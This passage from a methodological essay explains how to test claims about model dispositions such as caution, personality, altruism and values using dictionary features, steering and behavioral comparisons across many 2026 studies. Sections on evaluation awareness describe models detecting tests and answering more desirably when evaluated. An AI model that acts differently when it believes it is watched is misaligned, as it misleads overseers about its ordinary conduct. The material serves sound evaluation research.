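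Finally, they steered 12 of the features in all four models, on 16 prompts each. They set the strength as a multiple of each feature's strong natural activation, included random features of equal strength, and had language models score the shuffled texts without knowing the condition. Coherence ran from 1 to 5:

| Strength | Rise in texts showing the concept | Coherence, steered | Coherence, unsteered |
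|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × natural | 16–22 points | 3.0–3.3 | 3.1–3.6 |
| 2 × natural | 30–42 points | 2.2–2.7 | 3.8–4.3 |
| 4 × natural | About 50 points | Fluency collapses | 3.8–4.3 |

The unsteered scores differ because the researchers used a different sampling method at the higher strengths. The coherence figures exclude Gemma, whose texts scored below 2 even without steering. Scores with random features stayed within 4 points of the baseline at every strength, so the effects come from the particular directions.

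The results behind these averages varied by feature. At twice the natural strength, features for geology and for text in capitals worked in all four models, and those for religion, war reporting and nutrition worked in three. Features that detect particular words never worked, which fits the distinction between input and output features. The experiment can't show whether a caution feature would work equally well in every model, because it used small base models that continue a text, and the features that worked were mostly for topics and styles.

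### Personality features

Several studies in 2026 looked for features behind traits that are closer to dispositions. Zhang, Wang and Su studied the Big Five personality traits in a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Llama 8B (*From Representations to Behaviors*, 2026). For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of texts, each pair giving a high-trait and a low-trait reaction to the same situation. They kept features that fired on at least 80 more high-trait texts than low-trait texts, or the reverse. They then steered these features and had a language model and human experts judge the answers.

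They next had all the pairs rewritten in different words. If a feature responds to the trait, its preference for one side should survive. They also steered the selected features on TRAIT, a separate test in which the model gives advice about realistic situations and chooses between options. The results for the five features were:

| Trait | Gap in texts, original | Gap, reworded | High-trait choices, unsteered | Turned up | Turned down |
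|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 319 | 298 | 44.6% | 66.1% | 39.7% |
| Neuroticism | 274 | 151 | 21.2% | 44.1% | 10.2% |
| Agreeableness | 157 | 160 | 70.5% | 78.5% | 62.8% |
| Conscientiousness | 316 | 329 | 87.0% | 90.4% | 82.9% |
| Openness | 132 | 95 | 52.1% | 54.4% | 51.6% |

Three of the gaps hardly changed with the rewording, but the neuroticism gap fell by almost half. Steering moved all five traits in the expected directions, though openness moved by only about 3 points from one extreme to the other. At least 94 percent of the steered answers were coherent and contained a valid choice. An alternative method, which adds the average difference between high- and low-trait activations, raised neuroticism to 93 percent, but only 14 percent of its answers were valid.

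The rule for accepting features was lenient, because a candidate passed if steering clearly changed the trait in the answers to just one question. The results on TRAIT are still informative because its situations were new, but steering was compared there only with a persona prompt and the averaged difference, so the results don't show what a random feature of the same strength would have done.

The researchers also report that steering changed performance on social tasks in ways that match human psychology. For example, increasing agreeableness improved performance on anger management but reduced it on some tasks that call for acting independently. This is weaker evidence, because the psychological literature on the Big Five traits is large enough to fit many different patterns of results.

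Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, used the same model with a different dictionary and steered combinations of up to several dozen features. Judges then compared steered and unsteered journal posts. Language models judged correctly 94 percent of the time for conscientiousness and 50 percent for openness, while people did so 98 and 30 percent of the time. Openness was the hardest trait to move in both studies. Conscientiousness was among the easiest here but barely moved on TRAIT, perhaps because the unsteered model already chose the conscientious option 87 percent of the time. A comparison of P and Q would be limited in the same way if one of them already gave warnings in nearly every answer, because steering could add few more.

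*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports effects in both directions for most personality traits, with almost no loss of performance. Courtis and Hu caution that their method adds or removes language associated with a trait, without necessarily changing how much of the trait the model has in a psychological sense.

### Altruism features

Choices about money offer a test that depends less on language. In the Dictator Game, a player receives a sum and decides how much to give to a stranger. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct play it under prompts that differed only in whether they called it a "generous" decision maker, a "selfish" one, or neither. The model gave 49.1 percent when called generous, 22.1 percent when called selfish, and 46.4 percent with neither word, so most of the contrast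 comes from the selfish prompt.

To find features behind this contrast, the researchers repeated it with eight variations, including other sums, other descriptions of the task, and synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept only features that were among the strongest in every version and always pointed the same way. This left 2,048 features spread across the model's layers.

They then ran the generous prompt but gave some of the features the values they had under the selfish prompt, a method called activation patching. The group with the largest effect was 328 features that tend to be active on reasoning problems. Patching them lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, which is 38 percent of the gap between the two prompts. Patching a random group of the same size, drawn from candidates that the researchers hadn't linked to either reasoning or quick judgments, lowered giving by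 0.6 points. This is a strict control because those features had also passed the screening for altruism.

The effect also appeared in other games. The researchers combined 655 of the features into one steering direction per layer and applied it without any persona. In the Trust Game, a player invests money that another player may or may not return. Steering toward generosity raised the average investment from 16.4 to 43.2 percent of the endowment, and steering toward selfishness lowered it to 2.8 percent. Contributions to a public fund and offers in a bargaining game also moved in the expected directions.

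As a placebo test, the researchers steered the model on three short arithmetic puzzles, and its answers hardly changed. This rules out a general shift toward larger numbers, but a puzzle with one correct answer may be harder to influence than a free choice. A stricter placebo test would have the model divide money between two of its own accounts.

The altruism study is a good template for careful testing because it used rewordings, random features and new situations. Its intervention needed hundreds of features, which shows that a disposition can involve many more features than the one whose label names it. The altruism study and the two personality studies described in detail each used one Llama-based model, so none of them shows whether the same features would have equal effects in another model family.

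### A signal that no single feature captures

Sometimes a model represents something, but no feature in its dictionary corresponds to it. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied whether open models can tell when they are being tested. In Gemma 3 1B, they found a direction that helped to predict whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. The closest dictionary feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.198 with this direction, so the feature accounts for about 4 percent of the direction's squared length.

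Many of the features that differed most between the two kinds of prompt seemed to track formatting. Feature 547 was more active on test prompts, with an average of 23.1 against 15.9, and someone might have labeled it "being tested". But the researchers had varied the format separately from the purpose:

| Format | Test prompts | Ordinary-use prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark style | 1.6 | 1.0 and 2.7 |
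| Casual style | 44.6 | 46.6 and 13.8 |

Each format had two sets of ordinary-use prompts. The feature mainly separates casual prompts from benchmark-style ones, and its higher average on tests comes from the mix of prompts. The same could happen with a caution feature if the risky prompts are, for example, longer or more formal than the harmless ones. Nayan and colleagues treat this part of their work as exploratory, and it covers only one small model.

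Steering along a direction for evaluation awareness, without using dictionary features, had almost no effect when applied at a single layer in three Gemma and Qwen models. Steering at three layers made Llama 3.1 8B worse at distinguishing tests from ordinary conversations. Its score fell from 0.676 to 0.552, where 0.5 is guessing, while random directions had almost no effect. The two experiments used different models, so the number of layers may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, a failed steering test at one layer is weak evidence that a model doesn't use the information.

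Across the larger set of models, the strength of the internal signal was unrelated to how well the models identified tests in their answers (correlation −0.11). Ranking the models by the internal signal would therefore not have predicted their ranking by behavior.

### Three different conclusions

A successful steering test shows that a feature can produce a behavior, but not whether the feature contributes to that behavior in normal use or whether one model behaves that way more often than another.

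To test whether a model normally uses a feature, researchers can set the feature to zero wherever it fires and leave everything else unchanged. Subtracting a fixed amount from every token can instead push the activations into a state that never occurs naturally. Patching uses realistic values, but it shows only what carries the difference between two prompts. In the altruism study, Zhang and colleagues showed that their features carry part of the effect of the word "selfish". That result doesn't establish how much those features contribute to the 46.4 percent that the model gives without a persona.

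In a simple model, let $b$ be the share of answers that contain a warning when the caution feature is removed. Let $q$ be the share of answers in which the feature naturally fires, and let $e$ be how much each firing raises the chance of a warning. The overall share is then

$$w = b + q\,e$$

Suppose that steering has exactly the same effect in P and Q (all figures are invented):

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
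| Effect of the feature when it fires ($e$) | 20 points | 20 points |
| Answers in which it naturally fires ($q$) | 40% | 10% |
| Contribution in normal use ($q\,e$) | 8 points | 2 points |
| Warnings without the feature ($b$) | 22% | 43% |
| Warnings overall ($w$) | 30% | 45% |

The steering test shows no difference between the models. In normal use, the feature contributes four times as much to P's warnings as to Q's, because it fires four times as often. Yet Q gives more warnings overall, since most of its warnings come from other features or from parts of the model that the dictionary doesn't capture. A researcher who had measured only $e$ and $q$ would have wrongly concluded that P is the more cautious model.

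## Checking the claim against behavior

Firing rates and steering tests can together point to the wrong model, so researchers also have to compare the two models' answers directly.

### Writing down the prediction

Before collecting any answers, researchers should write down the behavior they predict from the feature result. "P is more cautious" is too vague to test. A testable prediction would be "On requests about medicines, savings and deleting files, the share of answers with an explicit warning will be at least 5 percentage points higher for P than for Q." This specifies the situations, the behavior, the direction and the smallest difference that matters.

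Feature results sometimes allow a sharper prediction. In the earlier contrast, P's caution features fired more often than Q's, by 1.2 percentage points on risky requests and 2.8 on harmless ones. If these rates reflect caution, P should give more warnings than Q on both kinds of request, with a larger lead on harmless ones such as recipes. If P gave more warnings just because it writes longer answers, its lead would probably be similar on both, so the second part of the prediction is less likely to come true for reasons unrelated to caution.

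The expected difference also determines how many prompts the test needs. If P's true warning rate is 35 percent and Q's is 30, researchers need about 1,400 prompts for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the 5 percent level. For rates of 45 and 30 percent, about 160 are enough. These figures are for two independent sets of answers. Since both models answer the same prompts, the number needed is usually somewhat lower.

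### Running the test

The prompts must be new, because those used to select the features will tend to confirm them. They should also cover the whole stated range of situations. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) measured the behavior of nine models in several registers. Two random halves of the test items from one register gave almost the same profile of a model, with an average correlation of 0.93. Between registers, the average correlation was 0.76 and the lowest was 0.37. Adding more prompts of one kind therefore makes a result more precise without showing that it holds for other kinds.

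Both models need the same system prompt, temperature, length limit and number of attempts, and reasoning should be on for both or off for both. The judges should see the answers in random order, without the models' names, and should come from model families other than P and Q.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) is a preregistered study that followed most of these rules. Each of the 25 models answered 20 everyday prompts five times. Three language models served as judges and rated the 2,500 answers, each skipping those from its own developer's models, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. One of the five rated traits was guardedness, which covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests. People's average ratings of the models' guardedness correlated at 0.63 with the judges' ratings, so observers can agree fairly well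 on how cautious a model is.

The same study shows why length and format need separate checks. The language models' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the people's ratings. Simple counts can also mislead. The models that people rated as more guarded used fewer phrases from a list of typical refusal wording (correlation −0.42), so Contreras did not interpret that count.

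Refusals can change the result entirely, as in this invented case:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | 30% | 5% |
| Answers with a warning | 28% | 38% |
| Answers without a warning | 42% | 57% |

Q gives more warnings overall, but both models give warnings on 40 percent of the requests they answer. If refusals also count as caution, P's rate is 58 percent and Q's is 43 percent. Researchers therefore have to decide how to treat refusals when they write the prediction, and should report all three rows.

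### Measuring caution and not something else

In 1959, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske described two requirements for a measure of a trait, and *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) applies them to language models. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same trait agree. Discriminant validity means that measures of the same trait agree better than measures of different traits do.

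Suppose researchers measure a set of models and find these correlations (invented):

| | Caution, rated by people | Politeness, rated by people | Firing rate of politeness features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate of caution features | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The caution features correlate with rated caution at 0.65, which is evidence of convergent validity if the sample is large enough to rule out chance. They correlate less with rated politeness, at 0.40, but more with the politeness features, at 0.80. The two groups of features may both respond to something other than caution, such as formal language.

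*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied these three comparisons to personality measures for simulated users. In 360 tests, 99 percent of the correlations between methods were significantly above zero, but only 68 percent also exceeded both kinds of correlation between different traits. It is thus much easier to show that two measures of caution agree than to show that they measure caution in particular.

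Researchers can correlate feature firing with ratings across each model's answers, since two models are too few for a correlation across models. In P's answers, caution ratings should rise as the caution features fire more, and politeness ratings should rise less. The same should hold for Q. If it holds only for P, the two models' firing rates don't measure the same thing.

A measure can be consistent and still be wrong. Contreras had each model respond 30 times to 300 statements about its own behavior. The guardedness scale was highly reliable by the usual standard (0.94, where 1 is the maximum), yet its correlation with people's ratings of the answers was −0.14. The ratings were reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to about 0.78, so noise in them can't explain the mismatch. Llama 4 Maverick's responses put it slightly below average in guardedness, while people's ratings put it almost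 two standard deviations above average. Similarly, a firing rate that stays the same across ten dictionary seeds is reliable but may still not measure caution.

Other studies also found that models' self-descriptions are a poor substitute for observing behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), direct self-reports had an average correlation of 0.04 with behavior, and the best indirect question reached 0.22. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that self-reported traits rarely predicted what models did in tasks. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), the relationship between self-reports and behavior was negative for several traits.

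In Contreras's study, the models' self-reports of responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, had a correlation of 0.53 with ratings by language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference was barely significant in a single test, so it is only suggestive. It is still a warning for feature studies, in which one language model typically labels the features and another rates the answers. The labels and ratings could agree because both models classify caution in a way that people don't, so people should rate at least a sample of the answers.

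### Value conflicts between providers

Counting warnings mainly tests style. To test values, researchers need requests that force a model to give up one good thing for another. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues created such requests for *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (October 2025). They started with 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Two Claude models and OpenAI's o3 then wrote user requests that put each pair in conflict, along with versions slanted toward each value. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests.

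A good test for P and Q would be a request from a user who has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. A model that hedges out of habit might drop the hedges when told to, while a model that gives weight to the risk of misleading the board would object.

Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each value in a request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of seven possible strategies, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favoring it (6). A language model then matched every answer to a point on each scale. The disagreement on request $x$ is

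$$D(x) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}\big(r_1^v, \dots, r_{12}^v\big)$$

where $r_m^v$ is model $m$'s score for value $v$ and SD is the standard deviation. If six models score 6 on a value and the other six score 3, the standard deviation is 1.5. The researchers used this as their cutoff and, after thinning out similar requests, kept about 44,000.

For the last step, Claude 4 Opus described in its own words which values each model expressed more distinctively than the others. The researchers assigned each description to the nearest of 26 categories and counted them. Many categories separated the providers clearly, but some did not:

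| Category | Result |
|---|---|
| Ethical responsibility; intellectual integrity | More common in Claude models |
| Emotional depth; critical thinking | More common in Gemini and Grok |
| Efficiency and resource optimization; professional and technical excellence | More common in OpenAI models |
| Business effectiveness; personal growth and wellbeing; social equity and justice | No clear separation between providers |

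Individual models still differed on values in the last group, with some expressing a value 4.5 times as often as others. For such values, a correct claim about two particular models would be wrong if extended to a whole family.

The agreement among five Claude models and among five OpenAI models is good evidence that developers influence their models' values. The evidence for Google and xAI is much weaker because the researchers tested only one model from each. The scoring also had a serious flaw because the prompt for matching answers to the scales included the models' names, so the judge's existing information about them could have influenced the results. A Claude model wrote the scales and identified the values, and the list of values came from Claude's conversations. The researchers selected requests on which the models disagreed, so the results don't show how often a user would notice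 a difference.

The refusals in this study suggest another rival explanation. Claude 4 Opus refused many biology requests outright, including one for a study plan in synthetic biology. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues attribute this to a separate safety classifier that Anthropic had deployed with the model. Such a filter makes the product more cautious, but the model's own features can't explain the filter's decisions. Researchers should test P and Q without outside filters, or at least report which filters were active.

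Differences between providers are less visible on prompts not selected for disagreement. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, gave 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit advice forums to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models chose options based on benevolence and connection least often, and favored exploration and growth over security and stability. Reversing the order of the two options left 92.5 percent of the choices unchanged. All three also gave security more weight in a women's advice forum than in a careers forum. A study of three models and four broad value categories could easily miss finer differences, but this one suggests that model families may agree on most everyday choices and differ mainly on hard cases.

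### Can the measures of values be trusted?

If a feature result and a behavioral test disagree, the behavioral test may be the one at fault. One common fault is response bias, a tendency to choose one end of a scale or one answer option regardless of the question. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated this bias from real traits by using pairs of opposite statements. Let $F$ be a model's average agreement with statements that indicate the trait, $R$ its average agreement with statements that indicate the opposite, and $m$ the middle of the scale. The estimates are

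$$\text{trait} = m + \frac{F - R}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{bias} = \frac{F + R}{2} - m$$

Suppose P gives 4 out of 5 to "I warn users about risks" and also 4 to "I leave out warnings". The statements are opposites, so equal ratings give P a neutral trait score. Both ratings are one point above the scale's midpoint of 3, so its bias is 1. A questionnaire with only the first statement would have made P look cautious.

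Bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation in personality scores across 56 models, compared with 9 to 16 percent among nearly 21,000 people. More capable models had less bias but still some. Bias also affected tasks that involve choices, such as lotteries. Free answers have no scale or option to favor, but bias can return when a language model judges them. For P and Q, researchers should put the safer option first in half of any forced choices, and ask the judge half the time whether an answer ignores a risk instead of whether it warns about one.

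*STONIC* examined a different problem, which is whether several ways of measuring a model's values give the same result. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, published in August 2026, used 5,144 situations from four collections and 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings. Each configuration rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses in both orders, and wrote a free answer. To test whether ratings predict choices, the researchers gave each pair a score $s$ of 1 if the model chose the response it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the other, and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. The effect is the average over the four collections, minus chance:

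$$\Delta = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{b=1}^{4} \big(\bar{s}_b - 0.5\big)$$

A model's ratings give some indication of its choices but do not predict them reliably. They met the study's full criteria for predicting choices in only 10 of the 35 configurations. Of the other 25, 18 had too few usable answers to calculate an effect, and 7 failed at least one criterion. The effect was positive in all 17 configurations with an estimate, with a median of 0.228. A typical model thus chose the response it had rated higher about 73 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

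Free answers matched the ratings less closely than choices did. When the researchers ranked ten values for each configuration, the median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices but 0.43 between ratings and free answers. In one situation, the model GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, chose a different response in every comparison, and wrote a free answer mainly about safety and legal options. A claim about the advice P gives to users should therefore rest on free answers.

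Free answers are also the hardest to score. Chetvergov and colleagues applied five automatic scoring methods to the same texts. One method found more than one value in 96 percent of the answers and another in 1 percent, and the two agreed on the main value only about a third of the time. Human annotators agreed only moderately. Rankings of the models by overall consistency were nearly identical across scoring methods, but that isn't much reassurance because all the rankings share the same data on choices. If P leads Q under one scorer and not under another, researchers should report both results.

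### How much do values change with the situation?

Two studies from September 2026 disagree on whether there is a stable disposition to measure. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, describe values as dependent on context. Their method, CFProbe, uses psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle with conflicting values opposite each other. They built 1,440 questions from 12 conflicting pairs and put them to ten models. GPT-4o scored, from 1 to 6, how strongly each answer expressed a value.

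Nine of the ten models gave conformity a lower priority in concrete conflicts than on a standard questionnaire, and all ten gave benevolence and tradition a higher one. The researchers then added pressure by telling the models that delay would cause a systemic failure and that they had to choose one side. Security rose and hedonism fell in all ten models. Part of this shift may come from the wording, since a warning about systemic failure makes security the obvious concern. Still, a comparison would be badly distorted if P answered urgent prompts and Q answered relaxed ones.

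In a framing test, the researchers invited ten models either to praise a value or to criticize it. When invited to criticize, all ten still evaluated self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) neutrally or positively, but only five did so for security. If P's caution reflects how much it values security, users may be able to talk P out of being cautious easily, so tests should include prompts in which the user argues against caution.

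To remove differences in style, the researchers subtracted each model's average score from all its scores, so the results show how a model ranks its own values. Security could have the same centered score in P and Q even if P expressed every value more strongly. GPT-4o also wrote the questions that it helped to score, although its scores agreed with human annotators' scores about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

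In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that models have a stable core of values. They gave each of 106 models 150,000 queries based on an international survey of values, and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people. Each model's answers varied around a fixed center, and in 11 of 21 representative models they varied less than the answers within any national group. The advanced models clustered together, close to a type of person that makes up only about a tenth of the human sample. Prompts that added social or economic pressure barely changed universalism and benevolence, but strongly affected power, stimulation and hedonism.

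This is the best evidence here for something stable, and CFProbe's result on universalism agrees with it. But response bias could also produce narrow clusters, because a model that prefers one end of a scale will answer consistently whatever the question. The researchers also illustrate the models' rigidity with a task of predicting emojis in tweets, where models often repeated the same wrong answer. This evidence is weaker because consistent mistakes are not the same as values.

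If most advanced models share nearly the same stable core, that core can't explain a difference between P and Q. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also found that successive releases in one family had different value profiles, so a result for one Llama release may not apply to the next. Turning on step-by-step reasoning made models 13 percent more responsive to prompts about risk and less responsive to most other kinds of social pressure. Comparing P's caution with reasoning on to Q's with reasoning off would mix this effect with any difference between the models.

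### How many models does a claim need?

The claim that P warns more often than Q concerns two particular models, and a large set of prompts can test it. The claim that firing rates predict caution in general is different, because each model provides only one point on the graph. For $n$ independent models, the smallest correlation that is significant at the 5 percent level is

$$r_{\min} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + n - 2}}$$

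where $t$ is the critical value of Student's $t$ distribution with $n - 2$ degrees of freedom. With five models, $t$ is 3.18 and the formula gives $3.18 / \sqrt{3.18^2 + 3} \approx 0.88$.

| Independent models | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 25 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.28 |

Correlations above 0.88 are rare in the studies above, even between two methods of measuring the same behavior. A study of five models will therefore usually miss a real relationship. If it finds a significant correlation, the estimate is probably too high, since a true correlation of 0.5, for example, reaches significance only when chance raises the observed value to 0.88 or more. Even 25 models can be too few. Contreras found a correlation of 0.40 between self-reported and rated verbosity, with a confidence interval that included zero, and estimates that confirming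 a correlation of this size would take about 50 models.

These numbers are valid only if the models are independent, and models from one family are not. They are so alike that *LLM DNA* (2025) could largely reconstruct the family tree of language models just from similarities in how they function. Suppose a study includes five Llama models and five Qwen models. If all the Llama models have high firing rates and give many warnings, and all the Qwen models have low rates and give few, the correlation will be close to 1. But the study has in effect compared only two families, and any other difference between them could explain why one gives more warnings.

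A common approximation for groups of equal size shows how much information is lost:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1 + (k - 1)\,\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

Here $k$ is the number of models per family, and $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ measure, from 0 to 1, how similar models in the same family are in firing rate and in caution. If both are 0.9, ten models from two families provide about as much evidence as 2.4 independent models. Ten models from ten unrelated developers would provide much more. With only two families available, researchers can check whether, within each family, models with higher firing rates also give more warnings.

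A claim that one family is more cautious than another needs evidence from several models in each family, including different sizes and releases, because comparing one model from each supports only a claim about those two models.

### Reading the result

Researchers should judge the result by its confidence interval as well as its significance. Suppose they predicted that P would lead by at least 5 points. Results with intervals from −2 to 3 points and from −8 to 10 points are both nonsignificant, but the first rules out the predicted lead, while the second leaves the question open.

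| Firing rate of caution features | Behavior | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Higher in P | P more cautious, as predicted | The claim has support in the tested situations. Whether these features cause the difference depends on the steering and removal tests. |
| Higher in P | Q more cautious | The claim is wrong for these situations, and the firing rate is a misleading measure of caution. |
| About equal | P more cautious | P is more cautious, but the features don't show it. |
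| Higher in P | Difference too small to matter | The feature difference is an artifact, the prompts did not bring out the disposition, or the models behaved differently because they recognized a test. |

The last row is the hardest to interpret because researchers may be inclined to keep the feature result and explain away the behavior. The simplest explanation is that the feature result is an artifact of the dictionaries or labels, so researchers should first repeat the earlier checks with new seeds and neutral text.

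If P's lead remains, the prompts in the behavioral test may have failed to bring out the disposition. Researchers can measure the caution features again on the answers from that test. If P's features no longer fire more often than Q's, the new prompts differ in some relevant way from those that revealed the difference. The prompts may also have been too easy or too hard. When both models warn in 95 percent of answers, or in 2 percent, the test can show little difference between them. Researchers who favor this explanation should write down a new prediction about specific situations and test it on fresh prompts, because otherwise they could keep blaming the prompts indefinitely.

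Awareness of being tested can hide a difference too. Contreras describes an earlier study in which models gave more socially desirable questionnaire answers, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as the growing number of questions made it clear that they were being evaluated. The effect was stronger in more capable models. If Q becomes more careful whenever a prompt looks like a safety test, it could match P in the laboratory but warn less in ordinary use. Researchers can check for this by comparing responses to obvious test questions with responses to requests that have the same content but include the typos and irrelevant details of real conversations. If P warns more than Q only on the realistic requests, test awareness is a likely explanation, and the claim about P should be limited to ordinary use.
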